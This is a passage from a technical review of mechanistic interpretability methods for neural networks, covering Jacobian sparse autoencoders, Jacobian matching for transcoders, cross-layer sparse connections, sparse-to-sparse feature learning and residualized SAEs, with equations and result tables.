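They also tested whether a graph helps to choose latents for an intervention. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. Across eight such prompts, suppressing a single latent for red raised the share of images with the requested colour from 36% to 56%. Adding three latents from the graph to the intervention raised it to 82%, while adding three that were active together with the red one raised it to 77%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The intervention destroyed the object in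 14% of images with the graph's latents, compared with 22% with the co-active ones. On a related model, FLUX.1[dev], where a vision-language model replaced the human judges, the graph's advantage was larger on both measures. The experiment supports using graphs over simpler ways of picking latents, but it doesn't compare transcoders with SAEs, because all the latents came from the same transcoders.

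## Constraining the derivatives between features

Transcoders make an MLP easier to analyse by replacing it. Researchers can also keep the MLP, put an SAE on each side, and train the pair so that each output latent depends on only a few input latents. The Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every output latent with respect to every input latent, measures this dependence. Derivatives are also useful for checking a transcoder. If it computes the right output in a different way from the MLP, its derivatives will usually differ too, and a loss can penalize the difference.

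### Sparse codes with a dense map between them

With 32 active latents on each side of an MLP, every active output latent may depend on every active input latent, giving up to 1,024 connections for a single token. Neither SAE's reconstruction loss penalizes these connections, because each loss is computed from one SAE alone.

Suppose that input latents A and B are always active together, with A the larger, and that the MLP turns them into the output $A\,u + B\,v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. An output SAE could use $u$ and $v$ as its decoder directions. It could also use $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$, with latents of $(A+B)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(A-B)/\sqrt{2}$. Both dictionaries reconstruct the output perfectly with two active latents, but their Jacobians with respect to A and B differ:

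$$J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In the first dictionary each output latent has one cause, and in the second it has two. The absolute values of the entries add up to 2 for $J_1$ and about 2.83 for $J_2$, so an L1 penalty on the Jacobian favours the first dictionary. The squares add up to 2 in both cases, so a penalty on squares would not distinguish them.

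If A sometimes occurred without B, the first dictionary would also need fewer active latents, so the ordinary sparsity penalty would already favour it. The extra penalty matters most when features tend to occur together.

### The Jacobian SAE loss

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train two TopK SAEs at once, one on an MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$. Write $z_x$ and $z_y$ for their codes. The function that connects the codes is

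$$f_s = e_y \circ f \circ d_x \circ \mathrm{TopK}$$

Reading from right to left, it keeps the $k$ largest input latents, decodes them with the input SAE's decoder $d_x$, runs the MLP $f$, and encodes the result with the output SAE's encoder $e_y$. The loss adds the absolute values of this function's derivatives to the two reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(x, \hat{x}) + \mathrm{MSE}(y, \hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial z_{y,i}}{\partial z_{x,j}}\right|$$

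With $\lambda = 0$, this trains two ordinary, independent SAEs. Decoder directions again have a fixed length, so the output SAE can't lower the penalty just by shrinking its latents.

The MLP's weights stay fixed, so the penalty affects only the dictionaries that describe its input and output. Farnik and colleagues first tried feeding the MLP the input SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ during training. This was unstable because the output SAE's training data shifted whenever the input SAE changed. They therefore feed the MLP the original activation $x$, so both SAEs train on activations that occur in the model.

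### A Jacobian small enough to compute

With 32,000 latents on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for every token, or a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens, but nearly all of them are zero. An output latent outside the top $k$ stays zero under a tiny change in the input, so its derivatives are zero. Derivatives with respect to inactive input latents are also zero, because the TopK step at the start of $f_s$ discards tiny changes in them. That step doesn't change the code itself, which already has only $k$ active latents. This leaves a $k \times k$ block, which at $k = 32$ has 1,024 entries, about a millionth of the full matrix.

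For an MLP with one hidden row of neurons, the block has a simple formula:

$$J^{\text{active}} = \big(W_{\text{enc},y}^{\text{active}}\, W_2\big)\; \mathrm{diag}\big(\phi'(h)\big)\; \big(W_1\, W_{\text{dec},x}^{\text{active}}\big)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP's input and output weights, $h$ holds the neurons' values before their nonlinearity $\phi$, and "active" means that only the rows or columns of active latents are kept. Each entry is a sum over neurons of the product of the input latent's effect on the neuron, the slope of the neuron's nonlinearity, and the neuron's effect on the output latent. The formula takes three matrix multiplications, whereas automatic differentiation would need $k$ backward passes.

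On Pythia-70M, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs on 100 million tokens took 72 minutes on one consumer GPU, while a single ordinary SAE took 33 minutes. Training two ordinary SAEs in sequence would take 66 minutes, so the penalty adds only about 6 minutes.

This saving also means that the penalty omits inactive input latents that would change the output if they switched on, and output latents just below the top $k$ that a larger change might activate.

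### Sparser derivatives at a small cost

Farnik and colleagues ran experiments on Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using 300 million training tokens and $k = 32$. Derivatives between active latents are rarely exactly zero, so they counted how many exceeded small thresholds such as 0.01, and found far fewer with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary ones.

The loss of quality depends on $\lambda$. At small values the SAEs behave like ordinary ones, and above about 1 every measure of quality gets worse. At intermediate values, around 0.5 for Pythia-410M and 1 for Pythia-70M, the Jacobian is much sparser, while the model's next-token loss rises only slightly more than with ordinary SAEs. Almost all the deterioration is in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues don't explain why, but the penalty may push the output SAE towards directions that are easy to compute from a few inputs,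 even if they are not the best ones for reconstructing $y$.

The number of derivatives above a fixed threshold could also fall just because every derivative shrank. Farnik and colleagues checked this by comparing norms that give more or less weight to the largest entries. Uniform shrinkage would reduce all the norms by the same proportion. Sparsification should reduce the L1 norm while the norms dominated by the largest entries stay about the same, much as $J_1$ in the toy example has a smaller L1 norm than $J_2$ but a larger maximum. At layer 4 of Pythia-70M, the penalty shrank the derivatives slightly but mostly made them sparser.

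### Whether derivatives predict larger changes

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but someone reading a circuit wants to know what happens when a latent switches off. At layer 15 of Pythia-410M, Farnik and colleagues subtracted 1 from one input latent at a time; the latents' median value is 2.5. In 97.7% of 10 million pairs, the output latent changed by almost exactly the amount the derivative predicted. In most of the exceptions, the derivative was near zero but the output latent changed a lot, because it was close to the point where it drops out of the active set.

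In Jacobian SAEs, varying one input latent over a wide range while keeping the others fixed produced a straight-line response in the output latent for 88% of 10,000 sampled pairs. Another 10% had a straight segment with a jump to zero. Ordinary SAEs gave fewer straight lines, so the penalty seems to make the map more linear as well as sparser.

This answers much of the objection that derivatives are local, but only for changes to one latent at a time. The product $z_1 z_2$ is linear in each latent when the other is fixed, yet its derivative with respect to $z_1$ depends on $z_2$. Similarly, the Jacobian can vary from text to text because it depends on the slopes $\phi'(h)$, whereas a transcoder's weights are fixed.

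### Interpretable latents, and harder-to-interpret connections

Individual latents were about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs at every odd-numbered layer of Pythia-410M, as measured by the highlighted-token test that Paulo and colleagues also ran.

The connections between latents are the method's new output, and Farnik and colleagues found them harder to interpret. They looked at the pairs with the largest average derivatives. In one pair from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, both latents fire on tokens such as "didn", "isn" and "couldn", just before "'t". The derivative is close to 0.39 in all of the top examples. In one of these the input latent is 16.8, so it would contribute about $16.8 \times 0.39 \approx 6.6$ if the response were linear down to zero. That is more than the output latent's total value of 5.7, so the other contributions subtract a little. The connection is clear, but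 it mostly shows that the MLP's output also marks the contraction, not that the MLP combines features into a new one.

The statistics on pairs also suggest that sparsity on each token does not produce a small circuit diagram for the whole MLP. Across 10,000 web documents, the median pair at this layer had a nonzero derivative only 6 times, while the average was 119, so a few connections are common and many are rare. The penalty doesn't limit how many different connections the SAEs use over a large amount of text.

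### A control with random weights

Heap and colleagues found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights get about the same automated interpretability scores as SAEs trained on real language models. Such scores may therefore be a poor measure of what a model has learned. Jacobian sparsity distinguishes the two kinds of model better. With both ordinary and Jacobian SAEs, derivatives were substantially sparser in trained models than in models with re-initialised weights. The penalty also made a larger relative difference in trained models.

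Farnik and colleagues infer that sparse connections reflect computation the model learned. The result supports this, but it again relies on counts above fixed thresholds. If training made the MLP respond more weakly to its input, the count would fall even if the pattern of connections stayed the same. The norm check addresses this problem for the effect of the penalty, but the comparison between trained and random models would need a similar check.

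So far the method works on one MLP at a time. Its derivation also assumes an older type of MLP. Most recent language models use gated MLPs, in which the outputs of one set of neurons are multiplied by those of another. Farnik and colleagues expect the derivation to be fairly easy to extend to gated MLPs.

### How a transcoder can take the wrong steps

Because a Jacobian SAE leaves the MLP in place, its derivatives are always those of the MLP itself, expressed in the two dictionaries. A transcoder's usual loss does not require its derivatives to match the MLP's. Olah (2025) shows how they can differ in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note whose claims he asks readers to treat with low confidence.

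The network to imitate computes the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two ReLU neurons per entry:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Most entries of $x$ are zero, and the rest are random numbers between $-1$ and 1. A transcoder trained on this data with a sparsity penalty finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training data the same point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder now learned an extra latent that detects $p$ and writes out the whole answer:

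$$y \mathrel{+}= p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The latents for the first three entries also rotated so that they no longer fire on $p$.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the dot product at $x = p$ is 3, the latent's value is 1, and the transcoder gives the correct output, $(1, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$. For this input, the transcoder uses one active latent where the original network uses three active neurons, so the sparsity penalty favors the shortcut. In Olah's experiments, whether such latents appeared depended on the product of the sparsity penalty's strength and the share of repeated data.

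The original network doesn't treat $p$ specially, so the latent describes a rule that the network doesn't contain. This causes errors away from the repeated point. At $x = (1, 1, 0.8, 0, \dots)$, the latent's value is 0.8. If no other latent fires, the transcoder outputs 0.8 for all three entries, while the correct values are 1, 1 and 0.8. Someone who read the transcoder as an explanation would also wrongly conclude that the first output depends on the second and third inputs.

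Olah points out that a transcoder can diverge only so far from the model's computation, because it must predict each layer's true output after a single nonlinearity. Similarly, sorting algorithms that had to produce the same memory contents after every operation would probably have to be the same algorithm. However, the toy example shows that a transcoder can still be unfaithful within a single layer.

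### Matching the MLP's Jacobian

At $p$, the MLP and the transcoder have the same output but different derivatives. For the first three entries, with $\lambda = 1$, these are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah proposes adding the squared difference to the transcoder's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

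The subscript $F$ means squaring every entry and adding up the results. The six off-diagonal entries each differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Changing $\lambda$ to $1/3$ lowers it to 2. No single active latent can do better, because the derivatives of one latent form a matrix of rank 1 and $J_{\text{MLP}}$ has rank 3 on these entries. To match the derivatives, the transcoder has to use separate latents again.

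Computing two full Jacobians for every token would be very expensive, but multiplying a Jacobian by one vector is cheap. For a random vector $v$ whose entries are independent and equally likely to be 1 or $-1$,

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\|_2^2 = \|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

In the example, $v$ can have eight sign patterns on the three entries. The two in which all signs agree give a squared length of 12, and the other six give 4, so the average is $(2 \times 12 + 6 \times 4)/8 = 6$, as before. Training can use one or a few random vectors per step.

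Adding this penalty removed the latent for $p$ in Olah's experiment, but the latents for the first three entries stayed slightly rotated. The note also gives two reasons for caution.

A transcoder can adjust its derivatives without really changing its computation. A latent with large weights and a very negative bias can have a value close to zero but a steep slope, so it changes the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to an L1 penalty. A tanh penalty, which comes closer to counting active latents, reduces the incentive to do this.

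An exact match between the Jacobians may not be desirable. If a real MLP spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features, its Jacobian contains one strong direction for the active feature and nine weak ones caused by the overlap. Olah regards the weak directions as artefacts of superposition that a good explanation should leave out. The loss should therefore bring the Jacobians closer together without forcing them to be equal, though how close they should be is an open question.

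### Beyond toy networks

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model's transcoders with Jacobian matching. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of the field, still lists it only as a proposed solution. But two groups have measured the quantity it would improve.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, computed the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in an 18-layer language model. It got worse as the transcoders grew, so more latents alone may not fix the problem. With $k$ active latents, a transcoder's Jacobian has rank at most $k$, the limit that skip transcoders also try to get around. Lindsey and colleagues instead replace the MLP with a sparse mixture of linear transforms:

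$$\hat{y} = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

Each active term applies a whole matrix $U_t V_t$ to the input, so a few terms can have a Jacobian of much higher rank. At the same number of active units, these mixtures matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did, although they were trained only on output error and sparsity. However, a transform has no fixed decoder direction, which makes circuits harder to trace and some transforms hard to interpret.

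Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similarity of only about 0.3 for an open transcoder on Gemma 3 4B. A matching loss seems to have plenty of room to improve on this, but how much it would worsen reconstruction and interpretability on real models is unknown.

### Sparse connections between cross-layer latents

Jacobian SAEs make connections sparse across one MLP. In circuits that span a whole model, each latent would ideally depend on only a few latents across all earlier layers. Transcoder latents have fixed weights between them, so one can remove most connections permanently rather than make them small on each token.

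One early attempt does this for cross-layer transcoders, combined with SAEs on the attention outputs, in the six-layer Pythia-70M. It gives every weight $V_{ji}$ from an earlier latent $i$ to a later latent $j$ a learned switch $M_{ji}$ that is either 0 or 1. Leaving out biases, the later code is then

$$\tilde{z}_{\text{later}} = \mathrm{TopK}\Big(\sum_{\text{earlier}} (M \odot V)\,\tilde{z}_{\text{earlier}}\Big)$$

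A penalty on the switches keeps most of them at 0. Two latents are then connected either on every text or on none, so researchers can draw a circuit without choosing a threshold for ignoring weak connections.

If training used only this sparse version, errors in early layers would corrupt the input of every later layer. The sparse version might also reproduce the activations through computations the original model doesn't perform. Each training step therefore also runs the transcoders and SAEs on the model's own activations. The loss combines the reconstruction errors of both runs, the mismatch between the two runs, and the penalty on the switches. Attention patterns still come from the original model, so the method doesn't explain them.

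Reconstruction improved as the penalty allowed more connections. In a run with a median of about 100 connections per latent, many latents and connections made sense, such as a latent for capitalised words after "of". But reconstruction was poor overall. Errors built up from layer to layer even with every connection switched on, and a large share of latents were dead. Ordinary transcoders and SAEs trained in the same way also had many dead latents, so sparse connections can't be the only cause. The results don't show that the circuits are clearer than those found by training normally and looking at the largest weights.

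Memory is a more basic obstacle. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents have about a billion possible connections between them, and the number of pairs of dictionaries grows with the square of the number of layers. Keeping switches for only 1,000 candidate connections per latent would reduce the billion to about 33 million, but the experiment didn't include this step.

A smaller informal experiment applied an L1 penalty to the fixed weights between a transcoder's latents and those of an SAE on the same MLP's output. The transcoder's latents often ended up with mixed meanings.

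Feature splitting makes sparse connections harder to achieve at any scale. If a later latent responds to animals in general, but the earlier dictionary has separate latents for animals such as elephants, lizards and cats, the later latent needs a connection to each of them. It would need only one connection if the earlier dictionary had a single "animal" latent. Matryoshka dictionaries might provide such a latent, but they would still need the specific latents wherever the model processes elephants and cats differently.

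## Predicting one layer from another

A transcoder predicts what a single MLP adds to the residual stream. A model can also be trained to predict the next layer's whole activation from the current layer's. Most of that activation is carried over from the current layer, so a prediction can look accurate without capturing anything the next layer did. Two methods from 2026 treat this carried-over information in opposite ways. Sparse-to-sparse learning trains each layer's latents to predict the next layer's latents, so it keeps features that persist. Residualized SAEs subtract whatever a linear map can predict and learn latents only for the rest.

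### How far copying gets

A layer turns $x_l$ into $x_{l+1} = x_l + u_l$, where the update $u_l$ is the sum of its attention and MLP outputs. Suppose the update is perpendicular to $x_l$ and has 5% of its squared length. If we predict $x_{l+1}$ by copying $x_l$, the error is the update itself, and its share of the next activation's squared length is

$$\frac{\|u_l\|^2}{\|x_l\|^2 + \|u_l\|^2} = \frac{0.05}{1.05} \approx 4.8\%$$

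Copying therefore explains about 95% of the next activation, even though it contains no information about the layer. A trained predictor that explains 96% of the next activation explains only 16% of the layer's update, because its error of $0.04 \times 1.05 = 0.042$ is 84% of the update.

Real transformers have a similar problem. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well the best linear map predicts one layer's activations from those of the layer before. Their score is

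$$1 - \min_A \|\tilde{X}A - \tilde{Y}\|^2$$

where the rows of $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{Y}$ are the activations of many tokens at the two layers, centred and scaled to a total squared length of 1. In models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama, the score was close to 0.99. It fell clearly when they predicted only the update, and they attribute the high scores partly to how small the updates are.

Subtracting the carried-over part doesn't make the regression harder. If $A$ predicts the next activation, $A - I$ predicts the update with the same error. The score drops only because the error is compared with a smaller total. With updates as small as in the example above, a score of 0.99 for the activation would mean about 0.79 for the update.

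A small average error can also hide exceptions. Some layers of OPT-1.3B had much larger errors on a few tokens, and Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that these rare nonlinear events strongly influence the model's behaviour. They also pretrained small models with an extra loss that pulled the activations of neighbouring layers closer together. This made the layers less linear, so two layers can have similar activations even when the computation between them is complicated.

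A low prediction error means little until one compares it with the error from copying the earlier layer's activations unchanged. It also helps to measure the prediction's effect on the model's output, since a small update may strongly affect later layers.

### Sparse-to-sparse learning

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train one sparse network per layer. It encodes the activation entering the layer and predicts the activation leaving it:

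$$z_l = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\,l}\,x_l + b_{\text{enc}}^{\,l}\big), \qquad \hat{x}_{l+1} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\,l}\,z_l + b_{\text{dec}}^{\,l}$$

This is a transcoder for a whole layer rather than for its MLP. The first phase of training allows 64 active latents and minimises $\|\hat{x}_{l+1} - x_{l+1}\|_2^2$, except at the last layer, where the loss is the KL divergence in the model's output. The second phase allows only 32 active latents and works backwards through the model:

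1. Fine-tune the last layer's network on the KL divergence, then freeze it.
2. Go back one layer and predict the next activation, $\hat{x}_{l+1}$.
3. Encode this prediction with the frozen encoder of the next layer, keeping the 32 largest latents.
4. Compare the result with the code that the same encoder computes from the true activation.
5. Freeze this layer's network too, and repeat until the first layer.

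The loss in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L}_l = \big\|\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\,l+1}\,\hat{x}_{l+1} + b_{\text{enc}}^{\,l+1}\big) - z_{l+1}\big\|_2^2$$

Because the next layer's encoder is frozen, training can't lower the loss by making the target trivial. Errors in $\hat{x}_{l+1}$ that leave the next layer's code unchanged also don't add to the loss. The last layer's latents are trained only to preserve the output, the latents before them only to predict those latents, and so on back to the first layer. The output therefore affects every layer's training, though it is a direct target only for the last layer.

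The loss still allows copying. If the next encoder mostly picks up information that was already in the stream, a network that passes this information on will achieve a low loss.

### Comparison with seven other methods

The experiments cover eight models: three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each method was trained on a billion tokens of web text with five random seeds, and sparse-to-sparse learning reused the same tokens for its second phase. Most of the baselines appear in earlier sections. The two new ones are crosscoders, which use one code for several layers, and an SAE variant with the same encoder at every layer.

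Kaneko and colleagues measured how strongly latents in neighbouring layers are connected by taking the dot product of each decoder direction with every encoder vector of the next layer. The table gives the share of a latent's total absolute weight that goes to its five strongest connections. It also gives the layer-averaged KL divergence in the output after replacing one activation, and the results of two steering tests. All numbers are for GPT-2 Large.

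| Method | Share of top five connections | Output KL | Sentiment shift | Truthfulness gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | 0.207 | 0.095 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.231 | 0.088 | 0.146 | 0.293 |
| TopK SAE | 0.272 | 0.081 | 0.162 | 0.352 |
| Transcoder | 0.295 | 0.075 | 0.155 | 0.332 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.327 | 0.049 | 0.174 | 0.432 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.344 | 0.067 | 0.170 | 0.391 |
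| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.060 | 0.178 | 0.412 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.545 | 0.046 | 0.197 | 0.498 |

Across the eight models, the average output KL was 0.048 for sparse-to-sparse learning and 0.052 for end-to-end SAEs. The difference is small, but it is surprising because end-to-end SAEs were trained on this measure. Sparse-to-sparse learning is also much faster than end-to-end training. On Gemma-2-2B it took 12.3 hours, compared with 50 for the end-to-end SAE and 8.2 for the ordinary SAE.

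The steering tests used the difference between the latents' average values on positive and negative sentences, or on correct and incorrect answers. This difference was added to the codes at all layers while the model generated text or scored answers. Each method's steering strength was set to change the output by a KL divergence of 0.05, so no method could do better just by steering more strongly. Sparse-to-sparse learning had the largest effect in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and was significantly better than every baseline in 12 of them.

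On GPT-2 Large, steering changed the probability of positive sentiment by about 20 percentage points. The truthfulness gains are harder to interpret. Kaneko and colleagues define them as improvements in multiple-choice accuracy, and their method's gains range from 0.308 to 0.550 across models. If these are fractions, steering raised accuracy by 31 to 55 percentage points, a very large effect for such a small change in the output. If they are percentage points, even the largest gain amounts to less than one of the 163 test questions.

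The connection shares are also surprisingly high. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 dimensions, and its dictionaries have 20,480 latents per layer. Two random directions in 1,280 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.02. If the encoder vectors had equal lengths and unrelated directions, a latent's five strongest connections would hold only about 0.1% of its total weight, but they hold more than 20% even in ordinary SAEs. This may be because the encoder vectors differ greatly in length, which could happen if many latents are nearly unused. It would be good for another group to reproduce these numbers before anyone relies on them.

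### Is it more than copying?

Two controls test alternatives to the method. The first uses the current activation as its prediction of the next one. The second skips predicting the activation and learns a matrix that maps one layer's code directly to the next layer's. The table below shows the results, averaged over the eight models. Its middle column shows how well a linear regression predicts the next layer's latents from the current layer's, both taken before TopK.

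| | Share of top five connections | Predictability ($R^2$) | Output KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | – | 0.323 | 0.208 |
| Direct map between codes | 0.766 | 0.309 | 0.185 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.048 |

The output KL is the best evidence that sparse-to-sparse learning does more than copy its input. Skipping the layer, by replacing its output with its input, gives an average KL of 0.208. Sparse-to-sparse learning reduces this by about three quarters, so its predictions must include much of what the layer adds that affects the model's output.

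Strong connections are poor evidence by themselves. The direct map has the most concentrated connections, but its output KL is hardly better than that of a copy.

The difference in $R^2$ is harder to interpret. Before TopK, a layer's latents are a linear function of its activation. Because there are 16 times as many latents as dimensions, they normally determine the activation completely. A linear regression from the latents should then do about as well as one from the activation, regardless of the training method, and $R^2$ would depend mostly on what information the next layer's encoder extracts. A higher $R^2$ could therefore mean that sparse-to-sparse encoders tend to extract information that passes through the layer unchanged.

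A further control used the same starting point and number of training steps but kept predicting the next activation rather than its code. On GPT-2 Large, it left 13.7% of the next activation's variance unexplained, compared with 14.2% for sparse-to-sparse learning, but its output KL was 0.068 instead of 0.046. The new target therefore improves the output with only a slight increase in squared error. By squared error alone, both networks might look worse than copying, which leaves 4.8% unexplained in the earlier example. Their errors are higher because a code with 32 active latents can't pass on a whole activation.

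The order of training also matters. On GPT-2 Large, the sentiment shift fell from 0.197 to 0.174 when training went from the first layer to the last, to 0.160 in random order, and to 0.157 without the first phase. Keeping 64 active latents in the second phase raised the output KL from 0.046 to 0.058, even though a larger code can hold more information. Kaneko and colleagues had expected that using the same limit on active latents in both phases would work badly, because the network could keep the predictions it learned in the first phase. Training on the activation and the code at the same time gave a weaker sentiment shift and often diverged.

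### What happens when predictions are chained

The networks train only on activations from the original model, so none of them learns to handle another network's errors. If $f_l$ is the prediction at layer $l$ and its input is already slightly wrong, the next error has two parts:

$$\hat{x}_{l+1} - x_{l+1} = \big(f_l(x_l) - x_{l+1}\big) + \big(f_l(\hat{x}_l) - f_l(x_l)\big)$$

The error at each layer combines the network's own error with what remains of earlier errors. If earlier errors pass through unchanged and are independent of new ones, 14.2% unexplained variance at each step would add up to about 57% after four layers. But a sparse code could reduce earlier errors, since changes that its active latents don't read don't affect it.

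Attention sets a more basic limit, because a whole layer's output at one token also depends on earlier tokens, while an MLP's output depends only on its input at that token. Each sparse-to-sparse network receives only the current token's activation, so it can predict information from earlier tokens only to the extent that this activation predicts it. Replacing every layer with its network would stop information from moving between tokens, so the prediction at each position would depend only on the current token and its position.

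Kaneko and colleagues inserted all the networks of GPT-2 Large at once, because their steering tests require it. Perplexity, the exponential of the next-token loss, rose by 6.8%, compared with 8.4% for the control that predicts activations and 11.8% for transcoders. The rise was so small that the original attention blocks must still have been moving information between tokens. Kaneko and colleagues warn that the test does not measure how faithful a recursive chain of predictions would be, so how quickly errors build up in such a chain remains an open question.

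Following single latents across layers raises a similar problem, because the resulting chain is easy to read but may leave out most of what happens between the layers. One latent at layer 14 of GPT-2 Large fires on praise such as "excellent performance". Over the next three steps, the strongest connections hold 31%, 29% and 27% of the total weight, so the whole path has only $0.31 \times 0.29 \times 0.27 \approx 2.4\%$ of the weight of all possible paths. Other chains split or merge, and one for local syntax gradually fades.

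In another check, a language model described 50 latents and their strongest successors, and a second language model rated 72% of the pairs as representing the same concept, compared with 48% for end-to-end SAEs and 2% for random pairs. This makes the connections more believable. But copying a concept from one layer to the next would produce matching pairs, so the test doesn't show that the method can explain how one concept turns into another.

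### Residualized SAEs

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, start from the same observation about carried-over information but regard it as a waste of latents. If every layer's SAE has to reproduce a feature that has been in the stream since layer 2, each dictionary needs its own latent for it. They therefore choose a few layers and fit an affine map (a matrix plus a constant) from each to the next, using 500,000 tokens. The later SAE trains only on what the map misses:

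$$r_{m+1} = x_{m+1} - (A_m x_m + c_m)$$

Here $m$ numbers the chosen layers, which may be several layers apart. To get back a full activation, one adds the map's prediction from the previous reconstruction:

$$\hat{x}_{m+1} = A_m \hat{x}_m + c_m + \hat{r}_{m+1}$$

Besides copying $x_m$, the map removes any part of the intermediate layers' computation that is linear in $x_m$. This leaves the nonlinear part of the computation and any information from other tokens that $x_m$ doesn't predict linearly.

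The experiments used BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents, trained on 500 million tokens. In Pythia-1.4B they covered layers 0, 6, 12 and 18, with 40 to 320 active latents per layer. In Gemma-2-9B they covered layers 2 to 26 at intervals of 4, 6 or 8, with 160 active latents.

| | Ordinary SAEs | Residualized SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, Pythia | 0.823–0.902 | 0.780–0.864 |
| Similarity of nearest decoder directions, Pythia, 80 active latents | 0.222 | 0.189 |
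| Probing with five latents, Pythia, 40 active latents | 0.849 | 0.879 |
| Probing with one latent, Gemma | 0.786 | 0.840 |
| Probing with five latents, Gemma | 0.865 | 0.901 |
| Rise in next-token loss, all chosen layers replaced in sequence, Gemma | 1.59–2.37 | 0.74–1.09 |

The residualized dictionaries are less redundant, with lower similarity between neighbouring decoder directions at every setting in both models. This probably helps with probing, because the probes could use latents from any layer. With ordinary SAEs, some of the five chosen latents may be copies of the same feature at different depths. But duplicates can't explain the improvement when the probe uses only one latent, so the individual latents also seem to be better classifiers.

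### Less variance but a better output

Residualized SAEs reconstruct the activations less well but preserve the model's output better in most settings. Poduval and colleagues conclude that the method shifts latents away from passively carried information and towards what the next layers use. Their conclusion may be true, but the comparison also gives residualized SAEs an advantage unrelated to feature quality.

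In one test, each SAE encodes activations from an unmodified run of the model, and all the reconstructions replace the originals. In Pythia, the last replacement, at layer 18, overwrites everything before it, so the output depends only on that reconstruction. An ordinary SAE builds it from $k$ latents per token. A residualized SAE adds $k$ new latents to a prediction made from the codes at layers 0, 6 and 12, so up to $4k$ latents contribute, or 1,280 when $k = 320$. The resulting loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the original model. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary SAE at layer 18 a larger code.

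The more realistic test inserts the reconstructions one after another in a single run, so each SAE receives activations already changed by those before it. In Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better when few latents were active, and residualized SAEs did better with 160 or 320 active latents. In Gemma, residualized SAEs did about half as much damage as ordinary ones at every interval. Even so, a rise of 0.74 in loss roughly doubles perplexity, so replacing several layers at once remains a crude approximation.

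Residualized SAEs have a plausible advantage in this test. When an earlier reconstruction changes the residual stream, the next ordinary SAE receives an activation unlike those it trained on. A residualized SAE first subtracts $A_m \hat{x}_m + c_m$, which removes the part of the change that the affine map predicts and keeps the SAE's input closer to its training data.

Poduval and colleagues also compared the damage from replacing all four Pythia layers together with the sum of the damage from replacing each layer alone. The joint damage was far below the sum for ordinary SAEs, but close to it for residualized SAEs once at least 80 latents were active. The combined effect of residualized SAEs is therefore more predictable, but not necessarily smaller. Joint damage below the sum isn't bad in itself, and some gap is expected when a later reconstruction overwrites an earlier one.

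Among the other SAEBench measures, targeted probe perturbation mostly improved, but spurious correlation removal usually got worse in Pythia. With 160 active latents and the same number of deletions in every layer, the spurious correlation removal score fell from −0.013 to −0.124. Chanin's audit found both measures unreliable, so these results are weak evidence of either improvement or harm.

### Keeping or removing what carries over

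Suppose a feature for French text enters the residual stream at layer 4 and stays there until layer 20. Sparse-to-sparse learning would ideally give it a latent at each of those layers, each strongly connected to the next. A residualized SAE would need a latent only where the feature first appears, and the affine maps would carry it forward. Its dictionary at layer 12 might have no latent for French, even though the model still uses the information there.

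The first dictionary is more useful for learning what the model represents at layer 12. The second shows more directly what changed since layer 6, because a latent for French at layer 12 would mean that the feature changed in a way the map failed to predict. But the map has no latents of its own, so if a layer does something important in an almost linear way, the map captures it and the residualized SAE leaves it unexplained. Skip transcoders have the same problem with their linear path.

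Both papers report a better output than ordinary SAEs achieve, although sparse-to-sparse learning favours predictable features and residualized SAEs remove them. The results are compatible because sparse-to-sparse learning also uses a training signal that starts from the output, and residualized SAEs also have a dense linear path around the sparse code. Kaneko and colleagues don't compare against residualized SAEs, so it is unclear which of these changes helps more.

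### One dictionary for several layers

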